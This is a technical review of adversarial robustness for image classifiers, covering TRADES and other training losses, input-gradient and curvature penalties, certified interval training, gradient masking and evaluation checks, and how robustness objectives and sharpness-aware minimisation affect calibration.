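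Teymourian and colleagues' warning signal for collapse in single-step adversarial training compares two gradients that the training already computes, one at the start of the attack and one at its end. The gradients point the same way when the loss surface is nearly linear and diverge as it starts to curve. In one run, the signal began to drop at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the PGD and FGSM accuracies visibly separated. Their training method draws a random step size for each pixel value and lowers the maximum step when a related measure of the two gradients falls. They report that it consistently prevented the collapse with the same settings throughout.

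### Plain adversarial training against TRADES

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) provides the fairest comparison of the two main objectives. It covers 40 pretrained image networks, each fine-tuned with each loss on six small datasets under three training protocols, for a total of 1,440 configurations. Both losses used the same ten-step attack at 4/255, and the researchers tuned the settings of every configuration separately. They tested each fine-tuned network on clean images, on images with common corruptions such as blur, and under AutoAttack with three kinds of distance limit, two of which were not used in training.

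TRADES did better overall than plain adversarial training, and its advantage grew with network size. It clearly helped convolutional networks and hybrids of convolution and attention, but the two losses were about equal for purely attention-based networks. The guide also reports that adversarially pretrained networks did best when fine-tuned with a different loss from the one used in pretraining. This was true of the top adversarially pretrained network on five of the six datasets. However, all of these networks were pretrained with plain adversarial training, so the different loss was always TRADES. The result may just be further evidence for TRADES, and it is weak evidence because TRADES would win on at least five of six datasets about 11% of the time if the two losses were equally good.

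The guide's total scores add up accuracy over the six datasets and five kinds of test, so dividing a total by 30 gives an average accuracy. This allows a rough comparison of the loss with other choices.

| Network and protocol | Loss | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| EdgeNeXt, small | Plain | 43% |
| EdgeNeXt, small | TRADES | 49% |
| ConvNeXt, medium, pretrained on ImageNet | TRADES | 52% |
| ConvNeXt, medium, pretrained on a larger set, then ImageNet | TRADES | 55% |
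| ConvNeXt, large, pretrained on a larger set | TRADES | 66% |
| Best network after 5 epochs instead of 50 | Best of both | 41% |
| Best network with only the last layer trained | Best of both | 43% |

Changing the loss improved the small EdgeNeXt by 6 points. The best large network beat the best medium one by 11, and the best result from 50 epochs of full fine-tuning beat the best from 5 epochs by 25. These figures suggest that the loss matters less than network size and training time, though the EdgeNeXt pair is only one case and may not be typical. More pretraining data helped less consistently, since the medium ConvNeXt did slightly worse with the larger set alone (50%) than with ImageNet alone. Adversarial pretraining helped most when fine-tuning was short or limited to the last layer. With 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, the best adversarially pretrained network ranked only ninth.

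The largest networks in the guide have about 90 million weights, and bigger systems mostly use plain adversarial training. Memory is one obstacle to using TRADES in these systems, because current implementations have to store the results of two forward passes, one for the clean image and one for the attacked image.

### Cross-entropy as the attacker's target

Mądry and colleagues argue that a small worst-case loss guarantees that no allowed attack will succeed. This holds for any input whose worst-case cross-entropy is below ln 2, or about 0.693, because a network that misclassifies an input gives the correct class a probability of at most one half. If the worst-case loss averages 0.1 across inputs, the robust error is at most about 14%.

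But the cap depends on the true maximum of the loss, and PGD gives only a lower bound on it. Even a perfect search could miss an adversarial example, because the input with the highest cross-entropy is not always one that the network misclassifies. Suppose an attacker can reach two versions of an image of class 1, and the network assigns class probabilities of (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) to the first and (0.45, 0.55, 0.00) to the second. The network classifies the first correctly with a cross-entropy of 0.92 and misclassifies the second with a cross-entropy of 0.80. An attacker maximising cross-entropy therefore picks the first and misses the adversarial example. With ten classes, a correct prediction can have a loss of almost 2.3.

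Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, call a change that raises the loss without changing the predicted class a pseudo-attack. Their remedy is to search for the change that most alters the whole predicted distribution. For a small change δ,

KL(p(x)‖p(x + δ)) ≈ ½ δᵀFδ

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the prediction is to each direction of change. The most damaging direction for a given ℓ2 length is the leading eigenvector of F. For an image with thousands of pixel values F is very large, but the same eigenvector can be recovered from a small matrix with one row per class, which makes the method practical.

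A large divergence doesn't guarantee that the predicted class changes either. If the clean prediction is (0.6, 0.4), changing it to (0.99, 0.01) gives a divergence of 1.18, while changing it to (0.45, 0.55) gives only 0.05. An attacker maximising divergence would make the network more confident in its correct answer. The formula also gives δ and −δ the same value, although one of them may raise the probability of the correct class. TRADES has the same weakness in principle, because its inner search also maximises a divergence. The weakness should matter less for confident predictions, which can change a lot only by becoming less confident.

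The margin avoids these problems because it is negative exactly when the network is wrong. For each wrong class, an attacker can search for the input change that most raises that class's logit relative to the correct one, then use the most successful change. If the searches are exact, this finds an adversarial example whenever one exists. The trainer still needs a smooth loss such as cross-entropy, so the two sides no longer optimise the same quantity and the game is no longer zero-sum. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey (2024) argues that adversarial training should take this non-zero-sum form and develops an algorithm for it called BETA. Robey also used BETA to estimate robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 30 steps from a single start, compared with 100 steps and five restarts for AutoAttack.

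### AI agents as loss designers

*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang et al., 2026) tests whether AI agents can invent better machine learning methods, and one of its 140 tasks is to design an adversarial training procedure. The agent can rewrite the inner attack and the outer loss but not the network, the data or the final evaluation. It sees working code for the methods it has to beat, which include plain adversarial training, TRADES and MART. MART gives more weight to hard examples, those where the network has low confidence in the correct class on the clean image. The baseline that looks strongest combines TRADES with adversarial weight perturbation, which applies worst-case perturbations to the network's weights as well as its inputs.

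Qwen 3.6 Plus combined these ingredients in the loss

CE(clean) + w · CE(attacked) + 6w · KL, with w = 1 − p

where p is the correct class's probability on the attacked image. An attacked image that the network still classifies with a probability of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.1, while one at 0.2 gets 0.8. Unlike MART, this also gives a high weight to an image that the network finds easy until the attack. Among the five agents' designs, it did best on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and worst on MNIST.

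GPT-5.4 produced what the expert reviewers considered the most distinctive design, and it was the only agent to use the margin explicitly. Its inner attack maximises cross-entropy plus a term that grows as the margin falls, which partly addresses the objection to cross-entropy alone. Its outer loss gives each example the weight

0.35 + 0.65 · max(1 − p_y, σ(−margin))

where p_y and the margin come from the clean image and σ is the logistic function. An image with a probability of 0.8 and a margin of 2 gets a weight of 0.48, and one with 0.2 and −1 gets 0.87.

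On the benchmark's eight trustworthy learning tasks, which also cover attacks, privacy and poisoned data, GPT-5.4 scored highest of the five agents at 39.4, compared with 45.6 for the best human methods. The agents had at most three test runs per task, and newer models have since superseded all five. Across the whole benchmark, the reviewers' main criticism was that the agents mostly recombined parts of the methods they had been shown, rarely added new components, and seldom explained why those components should help.

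## Robustness penalties that avoid adversarial training

Adversarial training is expensive because it searches for a damaging input at every training step. A penalty can replace much of that search if the loss around each image is close to a straight line. For a small change δ to an input x,

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + δ·∇ℓ(x)

where ∇ℓ(x) is again the gradient with respect to the pixels. If an attacker can change each pixel value by at most ε, the most damaging change under this approximation moves every value by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. The result is

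worst-case loss ≈ ℓ(x) + ε Σ_i |∂ℓ/∂x_i|

With an ℓ2 limit, the length of the gradient replaces the sum of absolute values. Training can minimise the right-hand side directly, using only clean images.

### Penalising the input gradient

Early versions of the input gradient penalty could not match adversarial training on large datasets. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that Ross and Doshi-Velez's version, combined with adversarial training, gave very good robustness to attacks such as FGSM, but that each of the two methods almost doubled the computation needed for training. A faster version in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) took only 50% longer than ordinary training on ImageNet.

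The best evidence for the method comes from Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*. They fine-tuned a pretrained Swin Transformer on ImageNet with the loss

0.8 · CE + 1.2 · ε Σ_i |∂ℓ/∂x_i|

which gives the gradient term one and a half times the relative weight that the first-order formula implies. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, the network kept 51.6% accuracy, compared with 56.1% for adversarial training with a three-step attack. Clean accuracy was about the same (77.8% and 77.2%). Computing the penalty's effect on the weights means differentiating through a gradient, so each batch needs five passes through the network. Ordinary training needs two and three-step adversarial training eight.

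The effectiveness of the gradient penalty depends heavily on the activation function, the nonlinear step between layers. With the penalty, a ResNet-50 using the smooth GeLU activation reached 30.0% accuracy under AutoAttack. With the usual ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero, it reached only 6.8%, and its clean accuracy fell to 16.9%. A ReLU network's input gradient jumps as the input crosses these corners, which gives gradient descent little information about how to reduce the penalty. Switching from ReLU to GeLU improved adversarial training by only about one point. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that the choice of activation and overly high learning rates at the start of training explain many of the earlier disappointing results.

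### Where the first-order picture breaks

The first-order approximation can fail badly even for a linear classifier, because cross-entropy itself is curved. For the linear classifier from the previous section, an attack of 8/255 lowers the margin by 4.8. An image with a margin of 5 has a loss of 0.007 before the attack. The first-order formula predicts a worst-case loss of 0.039, but the true worst case is 0.598.

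The same curvature lets a network lower its gradient penalty without becoming more robust. In a two-class linear classifier, scaling up all the logits lowers the penalty on any example whose margin already exceeds about 1.3, but it doesn't move the decision boundary.

The Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of every logit with respect to every pixel, and the loss gradient is Jᵀ(p − label), where p is the vector of predicted probabilities. When the network is confident and right, p − label is close to zero, so the loss gradient can be tiny even when J is large. Jakubovitz and Giryes proposed penalising the squared entries of J in 2018, which avoids this problem. Their penalty has the opposite weakness, because halving all the logits halves J without moving the decision boundary. Cross-entropy discourages this by rewarding larger margins.

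The penalty does help with ordinary corruptions such as blur and noise. In *TASER*, Kozyra and Reinert (2026) found that it raised a small residual network's accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 73.4% to 81.4%.

The network's own curvature is the other problem. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, add the second-order term to the approximation. For a correctly classified input in a two-class problem, let c be the increase in loss needed to change the decision, g the length of the gradient and ν the largest curvature of the loss in any direction. Under the second-order approximation, the shortest ℓ2 change that fools the network has a length of at least

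(g/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1)

With c = 0.5 and g = 1, this bound is 0.5 when curvature is almost zero, 0.25 at ν = 8 and 0.17 at ν = 24. Two networks with the same loss and gradient at an image can therefore differ greatly in how far that image is from an adversarial example.

Experiments show that ordinary networks are far from linear. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 4/255, an ordinary ResNet-18 had 38.0% accuracy after a single FGSM step but only 0.2% after 20 steps of PGD. After adversarial fine-tuning, its accuracy was 61.0% under FGSM and 56.9% under PGD. The fine-tuning had flattened the loss surface so much that one step reduced accuracy nearly as much as 20 did.

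Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then tried to produce the same flattening directly. Their penalty, CURE, measures how much the gradient changes over a short step:

‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖² / h²

Here h is the length of the step and z is its direction. Measuring curvature in all 3,072 directions of a CIFAR-10 image would take too much computation, so CURE measures it only in directions where it is likely to be high. The gradient's direction is a good choice.

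Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, instead penalise the largest error of the first-order formula anywhere within the limit:

γ = max over δ of |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x)|

In the linear example above, γ is 0.56, nearly all of the worst-case loss. No allowed change can raise the loss by more than |δ·∇ℓ(x)| + γ, so LLR, the method of Qin and colleagues, penalises γ and the first-order term together. Finding γ requires an inner search, so LLR avoids only part of the computation of adversarial training. But a few search steps are enough, and Qin and colleagues report that LLR trains five times faster than adversarial training on ImageNet, with 47% accuracy under a strong attack at 4/255.

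The table compares the penalties with adversarial training of the same type of network. The perturbation limit is 4/255 in the ImageNet rows and 8/255 in the CIFAR-10 rows.

| Penalty | Dataset and network | Attack | Penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | ImageNet, Swin | AutoAttack | 51.6% | 56.1% |
| Input gradient | ImageNet, ResNet-50 with GeLU | AutoAttack | 30.0% | 32.6% |
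| Input gradient | ImageNet, ResNet-50 with ReLU | AutoAttack | 6.8% | 31.6% |
| Curvature (CURE) | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 20-step PGD | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| Curvature (CURE) | CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 20-step PGD | 41.4% | 45.8% |
| Local linearity (LLR) | CIFAR-10, WideResNet | Attack on each wrong class | 52.8% | 49.8% |

LLR's lead depends on the strength of the attack. Adversarial training was slightly ahead, at 55.3% to 55.0%, under an attack that aimed only at the strongest wrong class. When Croce and Hein later ran AutoAttack on published networks, LLR's accuracy was unchanged at 52.8%, while the CURE WideResNet's fell from 41.4% to 38.5%. An adversarially trained network with early stopping reached 53.4% in the same evaluation. These penalties give real robustness, but their only clear advantage over well-tuned adversarial training is that they take less compute.

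### TASER

The penalties so far treat every direction in input space alike. TASER, short for Task-Aware Stein Regularisation, uses an estimate of where the training data lie. Let p(x) be the density of the training data and s(x) = ∇log p(x) its score, which points in the direction where the density rises fastest. For a scalar output f of the network, TASER adds the penalty

E[(Δf(x) + s(x)·∇f(x))²]

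where Δf is the Laplacian, the sum of the second derivatives of f over all inputs. The second term is large when the output is sensitive to movement towards or away from typical data. In the adversarial experiments, f is a smooth version of the margin with its sign reversed, and a pretrained diffusion model, a type of image generator, supplies the score.

Kozyra and Reinert trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation, both with and without TASER. The robustness figures below are from AutoAttack at 8/255. AWP stands for adversarial weight perturbation.

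| Training | Clean | Clean with TASER | Robust | Robust with TASER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.9% | 70.9% | 0.0% | 10.6% |
| Plain adversarial | 66.0% | 65.6% | 17.8% | 26.2% |
| TRADES | 67.1% | 65.6% | 18.9% | 27.7% |
| TRADES + AWP | 67.9% | 68.9% | 27.3% | 29.9% |
| MART + AWP | 67.0% | 66.1% | 25.7% | 31.2% |

TASER used alone took about half the training time of plain adversarial training but gave much less robustness. Adding it to adversarial training raised robust accuracy in every case and increased training time by 17% to 27%.

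However, the baselines are weak. Nearly all competitive CIFAR-10 training uses random crops and horizontal flips, and with these TRADES alone reached 34.4% robust accuracy, more than any combination in the table. Adding TASER to that run lowered robust accuracy to 25.7% and clean accuracy from 74.1% to 61.9%. With flips only, TASER gained 1.3 points of robust accuracy and lost 6.9 points of clean accuracy. Kozyra and Reinert suspect that the fixed score model gives the wrong directions for augmented images, though they haven't isolated the cause. If TASER and augmentation both reduce overfitting, TASER would have less to add once augmentation is in place, which could explain the shrinking gain but not the large loss under full augmentation.

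TASER looks more useful for corrupted data than for adversarial attacks. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, it reached 81.8% accuracy, slightly above the Jacobian penalty's 81.4%, and the two together reached 82.9%. But each training epoch with TASER took almost four times as long as with the Jacobian penalty.

### Losses that come with a proof

Certified training computes bounds on everything the network could output under the allowed changes to its input. These bounds can prove that no allowed change alters a prediction, whereas an attack can show only that a network is vulnerable.

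The simplest version passes intervals through the network. Suppose a layer computes 2a − b, and the inputs a = 0.6 and b = 0.2 can each change by 0.1. The output is 1.0 at the centre and can move by at most 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3, so it lies between 0.7 and 1.3. In general, for a layer with weight matrix W and bias vector v,

new centre = W · centre + v

new radius = |W| · radius

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so applying it to both ends of an interval gives the new interval. At the last layer, the method takes the lowest possible logit for the correct class and the highest possible logit for every other class, then computes cross-entropy from these. The result is an upper limit on the true worst-case loss, whereas PGD gives a lower limit. If the lowest correct logit is above all the others, the prediction is provably safe.

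Interval bounds take roughly twice as much computation as an ordinary forward pass, because each layer needs one multiplication for each interval's centre and one for its radius. This is still much less than a multi-step attack requires. The main drawback is lower accuracy, because the intervals are too wide. If two units both equal x, their difference is always zero, but interval arithmetic treats them as independent and gives a range of ±2ε. This excess width builds up over the layers. Training can keep the intervals narrow only by restricting the network's weights, which leaves less capacity for the task.

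On MNIST, proven robustness reduces clean accuracy only slightly. Croce and Hein tested a network by Zhang and colleagues (2020) with a proven robust accuracy of 93.32% at a perturbation limit of 0.3. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so its true robust accuracy lies between these two figures. It was the most robust MNIST network in their evaluation, ahead of TRADES at 92.8%, but its clean accuracy was 98.4%, compared with 99.5% for TRADES. For CIFAR-10 at large limits, Croce and Hein judged in 2020 that provable defences could not yet compete with the measured robustness of adversarial training.

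LLR's bound does not certify robustness because it depends on the true maximum γ, which gradient search may miss for the same reasons that an attack may miss an adversarial example.

### How gradient masking works

Without a proof of robustness, high accuracy under attack may mean only that the attack missed adversarial examples that exist. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference and found that seven relied on obscuring the gradients that attacks use. Their new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly.

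As described earlier, a training loss that inflates the logits can produce this effect. The gradient that an attacker follows is

(p_y − 1) ∇z_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇z_i

Scaling up the logits moves the probabilities towards 0 and 1 without changing the decision boundary. In a two-class network using standard 32-bit arithmetic, the correct class's probability p_y rounds to exactly 1 once its logit exceeds the other by about 17, and the first term of the cross-entropy gradient, which is proportional to 1 − p_y, becomes zero. At a gap of about 104, the other class's probability also rounds to zero, so the attacker has no gradient to follow.

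The CIFAR-10 defence on which Croce and Hein demonstrated this had a clean accuracy of 81.3%. Their attack on cross-entropy left it with 79.7%, while the full AutoAttack left it with 40.2%. AutoAttack's second loss, which rescaling the logits doesn't affect, is

−(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

where z_(1) and z_(3) are the largest and third-largest logits.

Small logits can mask gradients too, but by making the loss surface so bumpy that gradient ascent gets stuck at a local maximum before it reaches an adversarial example.

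### Losses that only seemed robust

Adversarial logit pairing, which Kannan and colleagues proposed in 2018, penalises the distance between a network's logits on a clean image and on an attacked copy:

loss = CE(label, p(x)) + λ · D(z(x), z(x'))

Kannan and colleagues reported that adversarial logit pairing reached 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 1.5% for plain adversarial training, against targeted attacks, which try to produce a particular wrong class, with perturbations limited to 16/255. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) found that raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 reduced accuracy substantially. With up to 1,000 steps, it fell to 0.6%. Kannan and colleagues accepted this result for the networks they had released but replied that their published figures came from other, unreleased networks.

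*Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019) points out that part of logit pairing's effect may come from smaller logits. Logit squeezing, the penalty on logit size described earlier, isolates that effect. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018), Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that logit squeezing gave almost no protection once they tuned the attack's step size and restarted the attack from many random points.

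The Max-Mahalanobis loss replaces softmax cross-entropy. It assigns each class y a fixed centre μ_y in feature space and trains the network to put each input's features g(x) close to the right one:

loss = ½ ‖g(x) − μ_y‖

The network then predicts the class with the nearest centre. Standard attacks treated the negative distances as logits and applied cross-entropy to them. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, noticed that the largest logit was usually near 0 and the rest near −200, a gap far larger than is needed for the gradient to vanish. Dividing the logits by a constant lowered accuracy under attack only from 24% to 18%. They then dropped cross-entropy and moved the features directly towards each wrong centre in turn, which lowered accuracy to less than 0.5%.

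| Change to the loss | Dataset and limit | Weaker attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial logit pairing | ImageNet, 16/255 | 27.9% | 0.6% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | Tiny-ImageNet, 16/255 | 31.8% | 3.6% |
| Logit squeezing | MNIST, 0.3 | 70.6% | 5.0% |
| Logit squeezing | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| Max-Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 24% | under 0.5% |

AutoAttack also defeated the Max-Mahalanobis loss. Accuracy was 89.5% under its cross-entropy attack but 0% under the attack that uses the ratio of logit differences. Combining the loss with adversarial training had seemed to give 55.0% accuracy under attack, but AutoAttack reduced this to 43.5%, slightly below the 44.0% of Mądry and colleagues' original network.

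Adversarial logit pairing may retain a small benefit. In Mosbach and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, it gave 10.7% accuracy under the strongest attack, compared with 6.7% for plain adversarial training. They could not tell whether the difference came from real robustness or from the loss being hard to maximize, even for their best attack.

The case for label smoothing as a defence rests on a similar misunderstanding of scale. *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (2019) argues that smoothing makes the logits' gradients more alike across classes, so that an attack of a given size changes their differences less. But smoothing also shrinks the logit gap the attacker has to overcome. To first order, an attack that turns class y into class k needs

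ε ≥ (z_y − z_k) / Σ_i |∂(z_y − z_k)/∂x_i|

Smoothing makes a network more robust only if it lowers the gradient by a larger factor than the gap. If it halves both, the required ε is unchanged. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) shows that smoothing can also hide weaknesses in adversarial training. It describes a training method that uses label smoothing to mask gradients, producing a network that looks robust to PGD and keeps high clean accuracy. The paper reports that some smoothing improves adversarial robustness, but too much reduces it.

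### Checks for a new loss

Testing a network trained with a new loss calls for a new attack loss. Tramèr and colleagues recommend one that is easy to optimise and consistent, so that a higher value always means a more successful attack. The margin is a natural starting point. The network's accuracy under attack also shouldn't change when the tester divides all the logits by a constant. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that this test exposed gradient masking in GAIRAT, an adversarial training method that reweights examples.

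Evaluations should also vary the search for adversarial examples. More steps, different step sizes and more random starts should make little difference to a robust network's accuracy. Mosbach and colleagues used 10,000 restarts per image on MNIST and found that, for some images, only a few starting points led to an adversarial example. A single-step attack should not cause more errors than a multi-step attack.

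Accuracy must also fall to zero as the perturbation limit ε grows. At ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can beat chance. Yet the reported accuracy at that limit was nearly 40% for an ensemble based on error-correcting codes, one of the defences Tramèr and colleagues studied. At ε = 0.031, their attack reduced the ensemble's accuracy from the reported 57% to under 5%. The gradient-penalised Swin Transformer passes this check, since its accuracy falls smoothly to zero.

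Attacks that don't use the network's gradients are a useful check on gradient attacks, because a gradient attack that does worse than one of them is probably failing. Outperforming them is only weak evidence that a gradient attack works, though, because they can fail too. SPSA, which estimates gradients from the network's outputs, left the logit-squeezed MNIST network with 54.1% accuracy, when its true accuracy under attack was at most 5.0%.

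Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, but Tramèr and colleagues argue that no automatic attack is sufficient, because each defence needs an attack designed for it. They broke all 13 defences they examined, although most of the original evaluations had already included such attacks. Some of the defences had been reported to gain robustness when combined with adversarial training, but many of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone.

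## How robustness objectives affect calibration

Adversarial training usually makes a network less confident, which can correct overconfidence or turn it into underconfidence. In *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) compared 71 robust networks from the RobustBench leaderboard with ordinary networks of the same architectures. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the ordinary networks were very confident whether they were right or wrong, and the robust ones were less confident in both cases. Under a PGD attack, the ordinary networks were even more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones.

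Grabinski and colleagues define overconfidence as the average confidence on wrong predictions, so lowering all of a network's confidences always improves its score on this measure, even if the network was already underconfident. They note that robust networks are not always better calibrated on clean data.

Croce and colleagues found that most RobustBench networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 are clearly underconfident, with a best temperature below 1. Their ECE averaged 0.21, compared with 0.04 for an ordinary network. Temperature scaling narrowed but did not close this gap. Networks trained against ℓ2 attacks could be better calibrated than the ordinary one, but that advantage disappeared after scaling.

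Other adversarially trained networks are well calibrated or overconfident. *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020) reports an ECE of only 0.011 for one such network on CIFAR-10, without scaling. In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) measured an ECE of 0.077 for another, nearly all of it due to overconfidence, compared with 0.047 after ordinary training.

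Adversarial attacks tend to produce confident mistakes, because an attacker who maximises cross-entropy gains by moving probability from the correct class to a wrong one. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) tested CLIP, a model that matches images to text descriptions, with changes to pixel values of up to 1/255. On most of the 16 datasets, the attack lowered the entropy of the predictions, making the model more certain as well as less accurate.

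Grabinski and colleagues found that the confidences of robust and ordinary networks separated right from wrong answers about equally well on clean images, so both were about equally suited to selective classification. Under PGD attacks, only the robust networks' confidences were still useful for this. But *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026), which compared many adversarial training methods under the same conditions, found that several of them improved robust accuracy while making confidence a worse predictor of errors.

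### Why worst-case training shrinks margins

Ordinary training keeps enlarging the logits after the network classifies every training image correctly. In adversarial training, however, many attacked images stay misclassified, and these errors limit how large the margins grow.

Suppose an attack lowers every margin of a two-class network by 2c, where c is the scale of its logits, leaving a margin of c on 70% of the training images and −c on the rest. The worst-case loss is lowest at c = 0.85, where the network is calibrated on attacked training images because its confidence and accuracy are both 0.70. Without the attack, the margins on the same images are 3c and c, so the network classifies them all correctly, but its average confidence is only 0.86, which makes it underconfident by 0.14.

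If longer training raises accuracy on the attacked training images to 95%, the best c rises to 2.94 and the average clean confidence exceeds 0.99. A network that gets 87% of clean test images right would then be overconfident. Differences in robust overfitting and attack strength may therefore explain why the measurements above disagree.

*Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) argues that adversarial training neglects predictions that are correct but have too little confidence. It proposes training on images altered to lower the network's confidence without making its prediction wrong. In one example, the network gave the right answer but with 2.3% confidence.

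Very large or very small logits can also make a network look more robust than it is. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) revealed this false robustness in overconfident models by fitting a temperature before the attack, but the underconfident model required searching for a temperature that made the attack succeed.

### Smoothing labels near the decision boundary

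Adversarial attacks can help locate poorly calibrated predictions even in an ordinary network. In *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured the smallest ℓ2 change to each test image that altered the network's prediction, then sorted the images into ten equal groups by this distance. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the network was most overconfident on the groups whose predictions were easiest to change, while ECE was close to zero for the hardest to change. ImageNet showed the same general trend, except that the network was fairly well calibrated on the group whose predictions were easiest to change.

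Part of this relationship is unavoidable, because calibration error must be small in any group where accuracy and confidence are both close to 100%. The distance is still useful during training, when confidence is close to 100% on nearly every example and can't be used to identify the difficult ones.

Their method, AR-AdaLS, gives each distance group its own label smoothing. After every epoch, it updates the target probability for the correct class:

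new target = old target − α · (confidence − accuracy)

Here α is a step size. The method measures confidence and accuracy on validation images in the same distance group, and it gives overconfident groups softer labels. The network trains only on clean images, so the method is meant to improve calibration rather than robustness. The table shows ECE for a WideResNet.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, corrupted |
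|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.025 | 0.061 | 0.182 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.008 | 0.043 | 0.140 |
| Label smoothing | 0.011 | 0.028 | 0.163 |
| AR-AdaLS | 0.006 | 0.023 | 0.132 |

The same update without distance groups gave an ECE of 0.012 on CIFAR-10 and 0.027 on CIFAR-100, so the grouping contributes. The AR-AdaLS results required new attacks throughout training. A version that takes less compute calculates the distances once, on an ordinary network. Its ECE on corrupted CIFAR-100 was 0.142, no better than temperature scaling.

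### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Worst-case training can also perturb the weights instead of the inputs. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. Each step first moves the weights w a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss L, then applies the gradient from that point to the original weights:

w' = w + ρ ∇L(w) / ‖∇L(w)‖

w ← w − η ∇L(w')

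Sharpness-aware minimization needs two gradient computations per step. In *Towards Understanding The Calibration Benefits of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained three networks on ImageNet with and without it. The last column is an average over five severities of impulse noise.

| Network | Training | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling | ECE, noisy images |
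|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 77.0% | 0.034 | 0.018 | 0.173 |
| ResNet-50 | SAM | 77.3% | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.069 |
| ViT-S/32 | Ordinary | 65.0% | 0.091 | 0.026 | 0.196 |
| ViT-S/32 | SAM | 69.2% | 0.030 | 0.012 | 0.079 |
| ViT-S/16 | Ordinary | 71.4% | 0.097 | 0.037 | 0.186 |
| ViT-S/16 | SAM | 75.4% | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.050 |

SAM's calibration advantage remains after temperature scaling, although it becomes small for the ResNet. The benefit on corrupted images also varies. With defocus blur, SAM reduced the ResNet's ECE only from 0.042 to 0.037.

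Tan and colleagues explain the improvement with an inequality. If p is the correct class's probability at the original weights and q its lower probability at the perturbed ones, then

−log q ≥ −log p − λH(p) + H(q), with λ = (1 − q)/(1 − p)

where H is the entropy of a two-way choice. They conclude that SAM implicitly rewards entropy. But the right-hand side is only a lower bound on the loss, so lowering the loss need not raise the entropy. The bound can also be loose. At p = 0.9 and q = 0.8, the loss is 0.22 and the bound is −0.04.

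SAM and adversarial training affect the margin of a linear classifier differently. In adversarial training, the attack on the input lowers the margin by an amount that grows with the weights. SAM moves the weights by ρ, which lowers the margin by at most ρ times the input's length, however large the weights are. SAM therefore doesn't stop a linear classifier's logits from growing once the classifier fits its training set.

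Tan and colleagues also propose CSAM, which gives less weight to examples whose correct class gets a probability above one half at the perturbed weights. On ImageNet, it lowered the ResNet's ECE further, to 0.012 before temperature scaling and 0.011 after.

### Sharpness and ECE during training

Morosini and colleagues tested whether calibration changes with sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss with respect to the weights. Measuring sharpness repeatedly takes a lot of computation, so they used a small network with two hidden layers of 200 units, trained on CIFAR-10. Training ECE and sharpness rose and fell together, with correlations over time between 0.63 and 0.92 across five optimisers.

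On test data, the correlation was at least 0.96 for gradient descent, stochastic gradient descent and SAM. It was 0.15 for AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight, and −0.10 for Muon, which evens out the size of an update across directions. With Muon, training ECE fell close to zero while test ECE stayed high. Even the high correlations are weak evidence of a causal link, since any two quantities that rise and fall over the same period will correlate.

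Morosini and colleagues explain the link through the robust margin m_ε, the smallest margin an attacker can produce within distance ε of an input. With K classes, they prove

ECE ≤ (K − 1) · E[exp(−m_ε)]

The proof starts from the gap between confidence and correctness (1 or 0) on a single prediction. This gap is at most 1 − p_y, which is at most (K − 1) exp(−m), where m is the ordinary margin. Since m_ε is never larger than m, the bound still holds when m_ε replaces m. Sharpness has a similar bound with the same expectation, provided the logits don't change too fast with the weights.

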